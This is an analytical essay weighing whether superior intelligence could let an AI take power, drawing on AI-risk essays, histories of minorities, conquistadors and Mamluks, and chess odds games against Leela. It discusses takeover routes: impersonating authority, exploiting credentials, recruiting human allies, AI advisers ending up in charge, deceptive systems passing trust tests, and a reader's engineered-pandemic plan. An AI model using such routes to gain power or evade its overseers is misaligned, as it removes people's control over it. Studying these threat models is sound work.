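In 1906, a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt took command of Prussian soldiers near Berlin by exploiting a flaw in the army: soldiers obeyed whoever wore an officer's uniform. He put on a second-hand captain's uniform, ordered some soldiers he met in the street to follow him, took a train with them to the town of Köpenick, arrested the mayor and left with several thousand marks from the town's treasury. But Voigt had only imitated an officer's authority, and the people who really held authority could still override him. His command lasted only an afternoon, and the police caught him within two weeks.

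A computer usually checks the password rather than the person using it, so a stolen password works as well for an intruder as for its owner. People are more likely to ask who is giving an order. The more a country runs on electronic orders, the more of its authorized users' power an intruder can steal without persuading anyone.

Grace noted that people with money and allies can use them to get more. The essay suggests further that power grows in proportion to the power one already has. The formula for this is dP/dt = kP, where P is someone's power and k is its growth rate. If k is the same for everyone, a newcomer's power stays the same fraction of a government's. To catch up, the newcomer must either gain power at a faster rate or find a way to gain a lot of it at once.

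*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* suggests that a big enough advantage in intelligence would allow such jumps. It gives the speculative example of a superintelligence that invents nanotechnology and covers the planet with solar panels. But it also doubts that any individual has made such a large, rapid jump since humans began allocating resources by privilege. Early humans gained power over chimpanzees without getting past property records or passwords, which did not exist until humans created them. Later escalations may be harder as people protect more of the world with better security.

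According to the essay, this may affect what people believe about AI. National leaders know better than almost anyone how much position matters, so they may underestimate what a vastly superior mind could do without one. The people who worry most about superintelligence tend to be self-taught outsiders, who may overestimate it.

### Keeping the keys

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable AI systems from becoming powerful ones. They argue that humans owe their power over their surroundings to technology, since ancestral and modern humans differ little in biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks how people developed that technology, if not with intelligence. This is a fair question, but it doesn't address who gets to use the technology afterwards, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly care about.

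In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design. An AI that rewrites its code to think twice as fast still needs permission to move a company's money. They recommend measures such as "least privilege", a security rule that gives each user or program only the access it needs for its job. They also expect organizations to make AI systems prove themselves on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anybody put it in charge of a factory.

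*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people are already giving AI control. The US armed forces use it widely, and many people let it answer their emails without checking the replies. A system that was good at seeming trustworthy would also pass the tests on minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor know about this problem, but they think engineers can detect and fix deception.

Their case depends partly on how well an AI could persuade people to give it access. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events such as elections. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do these things and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They also criticize the usual tests of persuasion. In one study, researchers asked people whether they believed a claim, or whether they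 would give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so agreeing to do so is very different from giving a stranger the codes to a power station.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that evidence is already falsifying both predictions. On forecasting, it cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that AI models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters. If the institute's trend continues, the models will catch up by mid-2027. But catching up would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of trained people, particularly teams with simple software.

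On persuasion, the post cites a 2025 experiment in which the AI model GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. The loser of a debate gives up nothing, so this does not test the prediction either. The post's other evidence is more relevant. It says a Replika chatbot may have helped persuade a man to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, which was certainly not in his interest. However, a single case can't show how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a system could do the same to an official who had no such thoughts to begin with.

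### Problems that are too hard

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Richard Hanania argues that beyond a certain point, more intelligence adds little power. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and the paperclip maximizer is Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.) Hanania has a background in political science, but he calls himself a novice on AI and says his confidence in the essay is pretty low.

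He thinks that most problems leave little room for more intelligence to help, because they are either too easy, like 5 × 5, or too hard, like predicting world GDP in 2250. His extreme case is making Xi Jinping resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs, which no amount of intelligence on any familiar scale would achieve.

He thinks taking over the world is one of the problems that are too hard. A program can become superhuman at chess by playing against itself, because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, but a simulation of China can differ from the real country. An AI could only find out whether its model of China was any good by testing it against reality, and to test it properly it would need the control it was trying to get. Societies also become more complicated much faster than they grow. A party of three people contains three pairs,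 and a party of six contains 15. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so China's 1.4 billion people form about a billion billion pairs.

The AI might instead improvise, outwitting whoever was in its way at each step. Hanania answers that the steps get harder. An AI that can fool a few engineers can't necessarily take over a state, and the longer it spent trying, the more time people would have to adapt and build other AIs to stop it. He argues that a truly intelligent paperclip maximizer would foresee this and settle for making its company more efficient.

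The CCP's own history counts against this argument. The party had about 50 members when it was founded in 1921, and it took over the country in 1949. Its leaders did not have an accurate model of Chinese society. They made disastrous mistakes and recovered from them, so taking power cannot require the kind of simulation that Hanania thinks impossible. The steps got harder, but the party's resources grew with each success. But the party's victory took 28 years, an army of millions and a Japanese invasion that weakened its main rival, and most groups of 50 revolutionaries fail.

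One of Hanania's readers replied that a superintelligence would not need such subtle manipulation. It could defeat humanity by brute force, by creating a deadly, highly contagious disease and a vaccine that makes people blind. This plan relies on biology instead of politics, so the AI would not need to understand the politburo, but it would still need laboratories to make the vaccine and people willing to take it.

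In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus gives a more general reason why clever plans fail. He uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the way the world resists our actions, and he thinks its greatest source is other people. For example, Vladimir Putin planned his 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and depended on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans meet with friction, while the machine can get people to do anything.

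He also gives examples of people thwarting machines. Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. Much of the data an AI would use to understand people is fake, because others have already faked clicks and users for money. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the whole public health profession, with far more information than any individual, could not get Americans to wear masks reliably.

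Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the takeover argument. Friction affects the defenders too, so an AI would only need to suffer less from it than they do. Putin's informants lied to him partly because they were afraid of him, and an AI that read intercepted messages and satellite images itself would depend on fewer people. Putin also kept control of Russia, where he already held power, after failing to take Kyiv.

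The more people a plan depends on, the more friction they cause. Public health officials needed nearly everyone to wear a mask, but someone who wants a laboratory to post a package needs only one careless employee. An AI trying only to do damage might need just a few such people, while one trying to govern would need a great many people to cooperate every day.

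## When have capable minorities ruled, and when were they ruled?

Small groups with unusual skills have sometimes governed millions of people. Others ran much of a country's trade, or built its most powerful weapon, and still had little say over what happened to them. Comparing these groups can show what a group needs besides ability to gain power.

Historical records of groups such as medieval moneylenders and conquistadors show who could read, had schooling, ran businesses or knew how to fight, but they don't measure intelligence. These skills depend heavily on upbringing, religion and law, so this history is not evidence that any people was innately more intelligent than another. It is still relevant to the takeover argument, which concerns an agent that does valuable work better than the people around it, for whatever reason.

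### Trade without political power

In many countries a small ethnic minority has run much of the trade. Sociologists call such groups middleman minorities because they stand between producers and consumers, or between an elite and everyone else. *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* (Bonacich, 1973) lists Jews in Europe, Chinese in Southeast Asia, Indians in East Africa and Armenians in Turkey as examples. In Cambodia in the early 1960s, Chinese people made up about 7% of the population and about 95% of the commercial class.

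Her explanation starts with migrants who plan to go home one day. They work long hours, save what they earn, and choose occupations such as moneylending, which don't tie up their capital the way owning a factory would. They also stay close to one another, which gives them cheap loans, partners they trust and loyal workers. In San Francisco in 1909, employees of Japanese laundries worked 60 to 72 hours a week, while those of white-owned laundries worked 49. Other firms struggle to compete. Customers, rival businesses and trade unions come to resent the newcomers for different reasons, and this hostility pushes the group closer together.

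None of this requires the migrants to be cleverer than their neighbors. Bonacich notes that most of them were not shopkeepers in their homelands and usually came from poorer classes. She does think culture contributes, because the same groups went into trade wherever they settled. Mandorff (2005) argues in *Social Discrimination and Occupational Specialization* that social exclusion can itself give a minority an advantage in some occupations, because people work better when they mix with others in the same occupation. For example, if outsiders shun a small group and many of its members keep shops, a child in that group grows up among shopkeepers.

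Success brought these groups some power. When governments in Southeast Asia reserved import licenses for indigenous businessmen, many recipients lacked contacts and capital, so they sold the licenses to Chinese traders. Bonacich thinks this made matters worse in the end, because governments that failed with mild measures turned to harsher ones. She argues that the groups' economic and organizational power made them very hard to dislodge. This is her answer to the objection that mass expulsion must be a sign of hysteria because such groups are usually tiny and have "little or no political power".

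Critics object that this comes close to blaming the victims. A shopkeeper's low prices may explain why his competitors dislike him, but they hardly explain a massacre. The idea of temporary migrants also doesn't fit families who had lived in a country for centuries, although Bonacich tries to include them by pointing to their attachment to an ancestral homeland. Her theory also does little to explain why people who had resented a minority for generations attacked it when they did.

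Amy Chua, a law professor, tried to explain the timing in *World on Fire* (2003). She wrote about "market-dominant minorities", who come to dominate the economy under free markets. Markets make the minority richer while democracy gives power to a poorer majority, so introducing both quickly can lead to seizures of property, attacks on the minority, or an alliance between the minority and a dictator. Her category is wider than Bonacich's and includes white South Africans, who took land by force and kept control of the army and the government until 1994. Critics reply that many of the worst attacks happened under kings and dictators rather than in new democracies, and that totals for a group's wealth lump a few tycoons together with thousands of ordinary families.

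### Jews in medieval England and Spain

The Jews of medieval England came from Normandy after the conquest of 1066 and probably never numbered more than about 5,000. Jewish men had a religious duty to study the Torah, so they were far more likely to be able to read than their Christian neighbors. The economists Maristella Botticini and Zvi Eckstein argue in *The Chosen Few* (2012) that literacy drew Jews into trade, medicine and finance. Some historians put more weight on the rules that kept Jews out of guilds and landholding, and on the Church's ban on Christians lending at interest.

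A few Jewish lenders became very rich. When Aaron of Lincoln died in 1186, several hundred people owed him about £15,000. The Crown took over his estate and set up a special office to collect the debts. It could do so because the king treated the Jews and everything they owned as his property. He protected them and in return taxed them whenever he liked. They had few means of protecting themselves. In 1181 Henry II ordered free men to keep weapons and armor suited to their wealth, but he forbade Jews to keep coats of mail.

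In March 1190, while Richard I was in France preparing for a crusade, a mob attacked the Jews of York. About 150 of them took refuge in the royal castle, where the mob and the sheriff's men besieged them. Most of the refugees killed themselves, and the mob murdered those who came out. Several of the mob's leaders owed money to Jewish lenders, and afterwards they burned the records of their debts at the cathedral. A loan gives the lender power over the borrower only as long as somebody will enforce it. After the massacre, the Crown had officials keep duplicate records of loans, which protected its own income better than it protected the lenders.

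Heavy taxes during the 13th century ruined most of the Jewish lenders, and Edward I banned Jews from lending at interest in 1275. In 1290 he needed money from Parliament, so he expelled the two or three thousand Jews who remained, and Parliament granted him a tax that raised about £116,000. Even if the Jews could still have paid him £1,000 a year, they would have needed 116 years to match that sum. Historians disagree about how far Edward expelled them in exchange for the tax and how far he acted out of piety or prejudice. He also turned on his Italian bankers, the Riccardi of Lucca, and seized their assets in 1294.

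Spain's Jewish population was far larger, and some of its members held high office. In the 11th century the scholar and poet Samuel ibn Naghrillah became chief minister of the Muslim kingdom of Granada and went on campaign with its army. His son Joseph inherited the post, but the family had no large following among the king's non-Jewish subjects. In 1066 a mob stormed the palace, killed Joseph and massacred many of the city's Jews.

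In the Christian kingdoms, Jews served as royal doctors, treasurers and tax collectors. Collecting taxes made them useful to the king but unpopular with taxpayers. For years Ferrand Martínez, an archdeacon in Seville, preached against the Jews despite the Crown's orders to stop. When John I of Castile died in October 1390, leaving an eleven-year-old heir, the Jews lost his protection, though they were as skilled as before. In June 1391 a mob attacked Seville's Jewish quarter, and the violence spread across Castile and Aragon. Thousands of Jews died, and tens of thousands converted to Christianity.

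Jews who converted to Christianity could hold offices that had been closed to them, and some rose quickly, which suggests that the law had been holding them back. Their rivals responded with new laws. In 1449 the city of Toledo barred Christians of Jewish descent from public office.

Two Jewish financiers, Isaac Abravanel and Abraham Senior, helped Ferdinand and Isabella pay for the conquest of Granada, which ended in January 1492. In March the monarchs gave the Jews four months to convert or leave. By traditional accounts the two men offered a large sum to have the order withdrawn, and the monarchs refused. Senior converted and Abravanel left. Estimates of how many others left range from about 40,000 to 200,000. The decree forbade those leaving to take gold, silver or coins, so their money was little use to them.

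### Ethnic Chinese in Indonesia

Ethnic Chinese made up perhaps 3% of Indonesia's population in the 1990s. Many of their ancestors had worked as traders and tax collectors under the Dutch, who did not reliably protect them. In 1740, Dutch soldiers and other residents of Batavia, now Jakarta, killed about 10,000 Chinese.

Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia from the late 1960s, closed Chinese schools, banned Chinese writing in public and pressed ethnic Chinese to take Indonesian names. His government kept them almost entirely out of the army and the civil service. But it gave a few Chinese tycoons monopolies and cheap loans, and they shared the profits with his family and allies. The best known, Liem Sioe Liong, had supplied Suharto's troops in the 1950s and went on to control the largest private bank and much of the country's flour and cement. These men suited Suharto partly because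 the public resented them, so they had no chance of replacing him, as a rich general might have tried to do.

People often said that ethnic Chinese controlled 70% of Indonesia's private economy. The figure seems to come from a count of listed companies that left out state-owned and foreign firms. Most Chinese Indonesians were not tycoons, and many kept small shops.

In 1997 a financial crisis hit Asia, and the Indonesian currency eventually lost about 80% of its value. On May 12, 1998, security forces shot and killed four students at a protest in Jakarta. Over the next three days, rioters burned shops and homes, many of them Chinese-owned, and men raped Chinese women. In many places soldiers and police stood by. More than 1,000 people died, most of them poor Jakartans trapped in burning shopping centers. Rioters also burned Liem's house, and so many customers withdrew their money from his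 bank that the state had to take it over. Suharto resigned on May 21.

The violence only partly fits Chua's account, because it came in the last days of a dictatorship. Elected governments later removed most of the discriminatory laws. Bonacich describes much the same resentment of Chinese traders in Thailand, but immigrants there found it easier to marry into Thai families and enter public life, and several of their descendants became prime minister. The two groups had similar skills, but the Chinese in Thailand had a much better chance of gaining office.

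Being hard to replace did not protect Uganda's Asians. They ran most of the country's trade, but Idi Amin, who controlled the army, expelled them in 1972, and the economy collapsed. Their economic value could have protected them only if Amin had cared about it.

### The scientists who built the bomb

The Manhattan Project is closer to a test of raw intelligence, since it recruited many of the best physicists in the world. It began partly because scientists lobbied Franklin Roosevelt. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped write a letter warning him that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein signed it, and Roosevelt set up a committee. The scientists had much less success when they later asked governments to restrain themselves.

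Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before they used it, hoping to prevent an arms race. He met Winston Churchill in London in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. A few days later Bohr (1944), in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, described the project's progress and warned that it could change relations between countries. Franklin Roosevelt received him more warmly in August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

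The two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that September and rejected the idea. Their agreement, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, also ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians". ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) Bohr had come under suspicion because he gave political advice, although Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American program, saw little danger that he would be indiscreet, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

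In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to meet Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. A panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then advised that no demonstration they could think of was likely to end the war. They added that they had no special competence in political or military questions.

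About 70 scientists signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) in July 1945. Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it back until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor President Harry Truman ever saw it. Truman might have been impossible to persuade, but Szilard never had the chance to try, because people with no special gift for physics controlled what reached the president.

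The scientists were also divided. In a poll of 150 of them in Chicago that July, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a chance to surrender, 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States, and 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The government listened to the scientists who agreed with it, and these included some of the cleverest, so the dispute was not simply between clever people and powerful ones.

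After the war, scientists spoke to the public and lobbied Congress, and they helped defeat a bill that they thought gave the army too much control over atomic energy. They had more success once they had allies with votes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed details of the bomb to Soviet agents, which helped Moscow build its own sooner. His spying probably changed the world more than Bohr's advice did, but it gave power to Stalin rather than to Fuchs, who was imprisoned.

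### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses and overthrew the Aztec empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, treats these conquests as evidence that an AI could take over the world without godlike technology.

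Kokotajlo draws this lesson from the conquerors' weaknesses. They had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo therefore guesses that they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés.

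In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer convinces people to obey. The newcomer doesn't need to defeat everybody at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. People join whichever claimant they expect others to join, as the ten officials would after their king fell.

The historian Matthew Restall instead attributes most of the outcome of the Spanish conquests to disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel swords (*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, 2003, in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012). He thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. Guns mattered much less because they were few, slow to load, and useless when the powder got wet.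 A man who had one was lucky to fire it once before using it as a club.

The numbers at the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, support his emphasis on allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors in 1521, or 80 to 200 allies for each Spaniard. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that they supplied food, shelter and local knowledge as well as soldiers. In 1520, after the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital and killed about half of them, the survivors recovered in Tlaxcala.

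It is unclear whether Cortés was using the Tlaxcalans or they were using him. In a later book, according to HistoryNet's review, Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky and survived a civil war among indigenous peoples. According to another review, on the history website Not Even Past, Restall claims that Tlaxcalan leaders planned the massacre at Cholula, which Cortés had described as his own preventive strike. If Restall is right, some of what Kokotajlo takes for Spanish cunning was Tlaxcalan policy. But a reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) finds Restall less convincing when he plays down Spanish weapons.

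Disease is the other main point of dispute. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after the Spaniards had fled from it in 1520, and it killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven them out. It also killed Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos, since an empire with 10,000 people for every invader would still have 1,000 for every invader after losing 90% of its population. One critic replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down.

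Kokotajlo's best answer is a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque. Between 1506 and 1513, he captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Plague did not help him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, he had superior ships, and he too relied on local allies.

The conquests are still relevant to AI, even though disease and allies make them less miraculous. A thousand Spaniards ended up in charge of an alliance that was overwhelmingly native, perhaps partly because the allies distrusted each other. The Tlaxcalans would have hated to serve under a neighboring city, and a foreigner with few men may have looked like a safer leader. They also had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain imposed, because, as Carballo explains, Mesoamerican empires collected tribute and otherwise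 largely left subject cities alone.

The alliances outlasted the Aztec Empire. According to Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012), Huejotzingo's warriors later fought for Spain as far away as Guatemala, and in the 1690s Maya companies with their own officers were still helping the Spaniards fight other Maya. An AI with human allies might likewise use one group against another. In a scenario Kokotajlo imagines, a faction of humans with AI advisers defeats the others, and by the end the advisers are in charge.

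The Spaniards' success does not show that they were more intelligent. Pizarro could not read. Restall argues that seizing a ruler, recruiting native allies and using displays of terror were standard methods that Spaniards and Portuguese had developed over about a century. On this point he and Kokotajlo largely agree. The conquerors had the advantage of knowing how such encounters went, which their victims did not, but that advantage shrank once people learned. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, rebelled and wiped out four columns of their reinforcements, although he failed to retake Cuzco, the Inca capital.

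The conquerors also failed to keep what they won. The Spanish Crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, who spent his last years petitioning for rewards. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Lasting power went to the king of Spain, who never visited America but had the right to appoint its governors.

### Servants who displaced their masters

The Mamluks of Egypt started out as slave soldiers inside the palace. Most were Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea. Dealers sold them as boys, and their owners trained them as cavalry. Rulers liked them because they had no family or tribe nearby to compete for their loyalty. In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built an elite regiment of perhaps 1,000 of them.

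Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt died in November 1249, during a French crusade against the country. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death and kept the government running while the Mamluks, soldiers who had been bought as slaves, helped defeat the crusaders. The new sultan, Turanshah, began to give the best posts to his own followers. In May 1250 the Mamluks murdered him, put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, and soon replaced her with one of their own commanders. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. They had no hereditary claim to the throne, so in 1261 they installed a caliph in Cairo, a religious figurehead whose approval made their rule look lawful.

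Al-Salih had chosen slaves with no other loyalties, so nothing tied them to his successor. They had the weapons and the training, the country needed them in an emergency, and they could act together. Intelligence presumably helped them judge the timing, but they were in the palace because al-Salih had bought them to serve there.

In the Frankish kingdom, which covered much of modern France and western Germany, royal officials took power from the Merovingian kings over generations. The kings' chief official, the mayor of the palace, managed the royal household and lands. Around 656, a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on the throne, but rival nobles captured and killed Grimoald. His relatives recovered the office, won battles, and rewarded followers with land. One of them, Charles Martel, governed without a king for his last four years.

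Before taking the crown in 751, Charles Martel's son Pippin asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for a man without royal power to be called king. The pope, who needed an ally in Italy, answered that the man with the power should have the title. Pippin sent the last Merovingian king to a monastery. Grimoald had also been mayor of the palace, almost a century earlier, but he lacked the support of the other nobles and did not have a pope's approval.

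### What the winners had

The table compares the cases. The numbers are rough, and "arms" means weapons that the group itself controlled.

| Group | Numbers | Skills | Arms | Allies | Office | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in England, to 1290 | 5,000 at most | Literacy, finance | Very few | The king | Almost none | The king expelled them |
| Jews in Spain, to 1492 | A few percent of the population | Literacy, medicine, finance | Few | Kings, some nobles | Treasurers, tax collectors | The monarchs made them convert or leave |
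| Chinese in Indonesia, to 1998 | About 3% of the population | Trade, finance | Almost none | Suharto | Almost none | Rioters attacked them, and legal equality came later |
| Atomic scientists who urged restraint | Bohr, Franck's committee, about 70 petitioners | Physics | None | A few officials | Advisers at most | Leaders rejected or never saw their advice |
| Cortés | 500, later about 1,000 | Fighting, experience of conquest | Steel, horses, cannons | 80,000–200,000 warriors | A disputed command | Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years |
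| Pizarro | 168 at first | Fighting, experience of conquest | Steel, horses, a few guns | Inca factions | A royal license | Spain ruled Peru until the 1820s |
| Mamluks | About 1,000 in the main regiment | Cavalry warfare | Yes | The sultan's widow | Royal guard | They ruled Egypt for 267 years |
| Carolingian mayors | One family and its followers | War, administration | Yes | Nobles, the pope | Head of the royal household | They became kings |

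The groups that gained power had their own weapons, while the others depended on weapons someone else controlled. The bomb's critics had helped make the most powerful weapon yet built, but they handed it to the army. But weapons alone were not enough, as Grimoald found. The groups that gained power also had partners who benefited from their rise, at least at first.

Arms are not always necessary to rule. Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, dominated Florence for thirty years from 1434, mostly as a private citizen. He lent money to people who then voted as he wished, and he was friends with Francesco Sforza, a mercenary commander who became duke of Milan. But as a Florentine, Cosimo could also hold office, marry into other leading families and put his friends on the ballot, none of which a Jewish banker in Seville could do, however good he was with money.

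The contrast between traders and soldiers also comes partly from how scholars sort their cases. Laws pushed many minorities into trade by barring them from serving in the army, owning land or governing, so commercial skill and political weakness went together without the skill causing the weakness. Scholars usually call a minority that conquers its neighbors something else, such as an aristocracy or a colonial power. Capable groups that neither ruled nor suffered rarely become famous. Many of the French Protestants who fled to London and Berlin in the 1680s were skilled weavers and watchmakers, and within a few generations their descendants had mostly blended in.

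Fame distorts the record of conquest even more. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. He says that Cortés and Pizarro overthrew the two biggest empires in the Americas, and that the conquistadors did not fail many times for each success. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, including early campaigns in Yucatán and Oaxaca and a disastrous journey into the Amazon. Such conquests may still be occasionally possible, as Kokotajlo claims, but the failures matter a great deal when estimating how likely one is.

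Suppose 100 small armed groups try to seize a state and three succeed. If popular histories describe all three successes but only five of the 97 failures, readers will think three in eight attempts succeed, more than twelve times the true rate. Winners also wrote much of the history. Cortés described his own brilliance in letters to the king who could reward him, and chroniclers who worked for Pippin's family portrayed the last Merovingians as useless.

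A fairer test would be to take a complete list, such as every Spanish expedition to the American mainland before 1550 or every regiment of slave soldiers in the medieval Islamic world, and count how many ended up ruling. This would still be weak evidence about raw intelligence, but it would show roughly how often small, skilled, armed groups take power.

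## How far can better thinking make up for fewer resources?

Better thinking can make up for missing resources only where there is room to do better than people already do. Tic-tac-toe has no such room, since perfect play only leads to a draw. Grace adds that forks have little room for improvement, because a handle with prongs already gives people most of what any fork could.

Contests are different because success depends on being better than the opponent, so even a small improvement is useful until the other side matches it. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with the courts reaching much the same results as before. A superintelligence might therefore win a lot from opponents without comparable help but very little from those who had it.

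Chess and Go have plenty of headroom above the best humans. Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, puts Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853 and the chess program Stockfish 14 at about 3549. By the formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in 100 games. (This is rough, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs.)

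These predictions apply to games in which both sides start with the same pieces, but in the takeover argument the more intelligent side starts with much less. Chess has a traditional way to study that situation, called playing at odds, in which the stronger player gives up a piece before the game begins.

### Playing without a queen

The blogger titotal has a rating of about 1100, which by the formula means a one in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish on equal terms. With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, titotal won two out of four. With only an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and played about 30 more before winning one.

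The method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points, and a set without the queen 30. Once both sides have lost all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, so the lead has grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. From this, titotal concludes that there is always some shortage of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

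A commenter on the forum version of the essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, objected that Stockfish is the wrong opponent. It chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is a queen down, it does little to favor moves that a human would probably answer badly. The commenter thought that a program trained to exploit human mistakes would crush someone of titotal's strength even without its queen.

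The volunteers behind the chess program Leela have built programs of this kind. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how they trained Leela on games at knight odds against another program that imitated strong human players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs these bots on his home computers, and anyone can play them online. The table gives some of their results. "Blitz" means about three minutes for each player plus a second or two per move. In slow games, each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move.

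| Leela played without | Speed | Human opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9½–4½ |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Slow | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, for a knight | Blitz | Felix Xie | Won 32–25 |
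| A queen, for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura expected Leela's missing rook to matter more than it did. Nakamura also drew a match against Leela when it played without its queen, in games even faster than blitz.

The most recent results are from a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and its human opponent gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize. Leela often steered toward blocked positions where a human could not see how to make progress without giving material back, and beating it took more than 70 moves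 on average.

The slow games better show how much extra material helps a player who has time to use it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event with prize money for wins and draws. Leela scored 22 points out of 31 at rook odds. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating of 2321, which is 155 points above the opposition. In blitz at the same odds, Leela's results against the top grandmasters correspond to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher. Kaufman puts the usual difference between blitz and slow chess at about 500 points, so the extra time seems to help humans a little more when they start with extra material. He estimates that an international master, the rank below grandmaster, would break even against Leela in slow games at rook odds.

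Even with an extra rook and 90 minutes, the humans found it hard to win. Kaufman had Stockfish grade their moves and found that nobody had won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%. Most of the players were also young and probably better than their ratings suggested.

Leela has quickly become better at giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2023) estimated that the bot performed at about 2600 without a knight. Two years later it was performing 300 points higher without a rook, in somewhat faster games. Programs had already been far better than humans at ordinary chess for many years, so most of the gain presumably came from getting better at beating humans in particular. The bots had played over a million games by December 2025. Someone planning to seize a country can't practice that many times, though an AI might practice on simulated people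 if it could make the simulations good enough.

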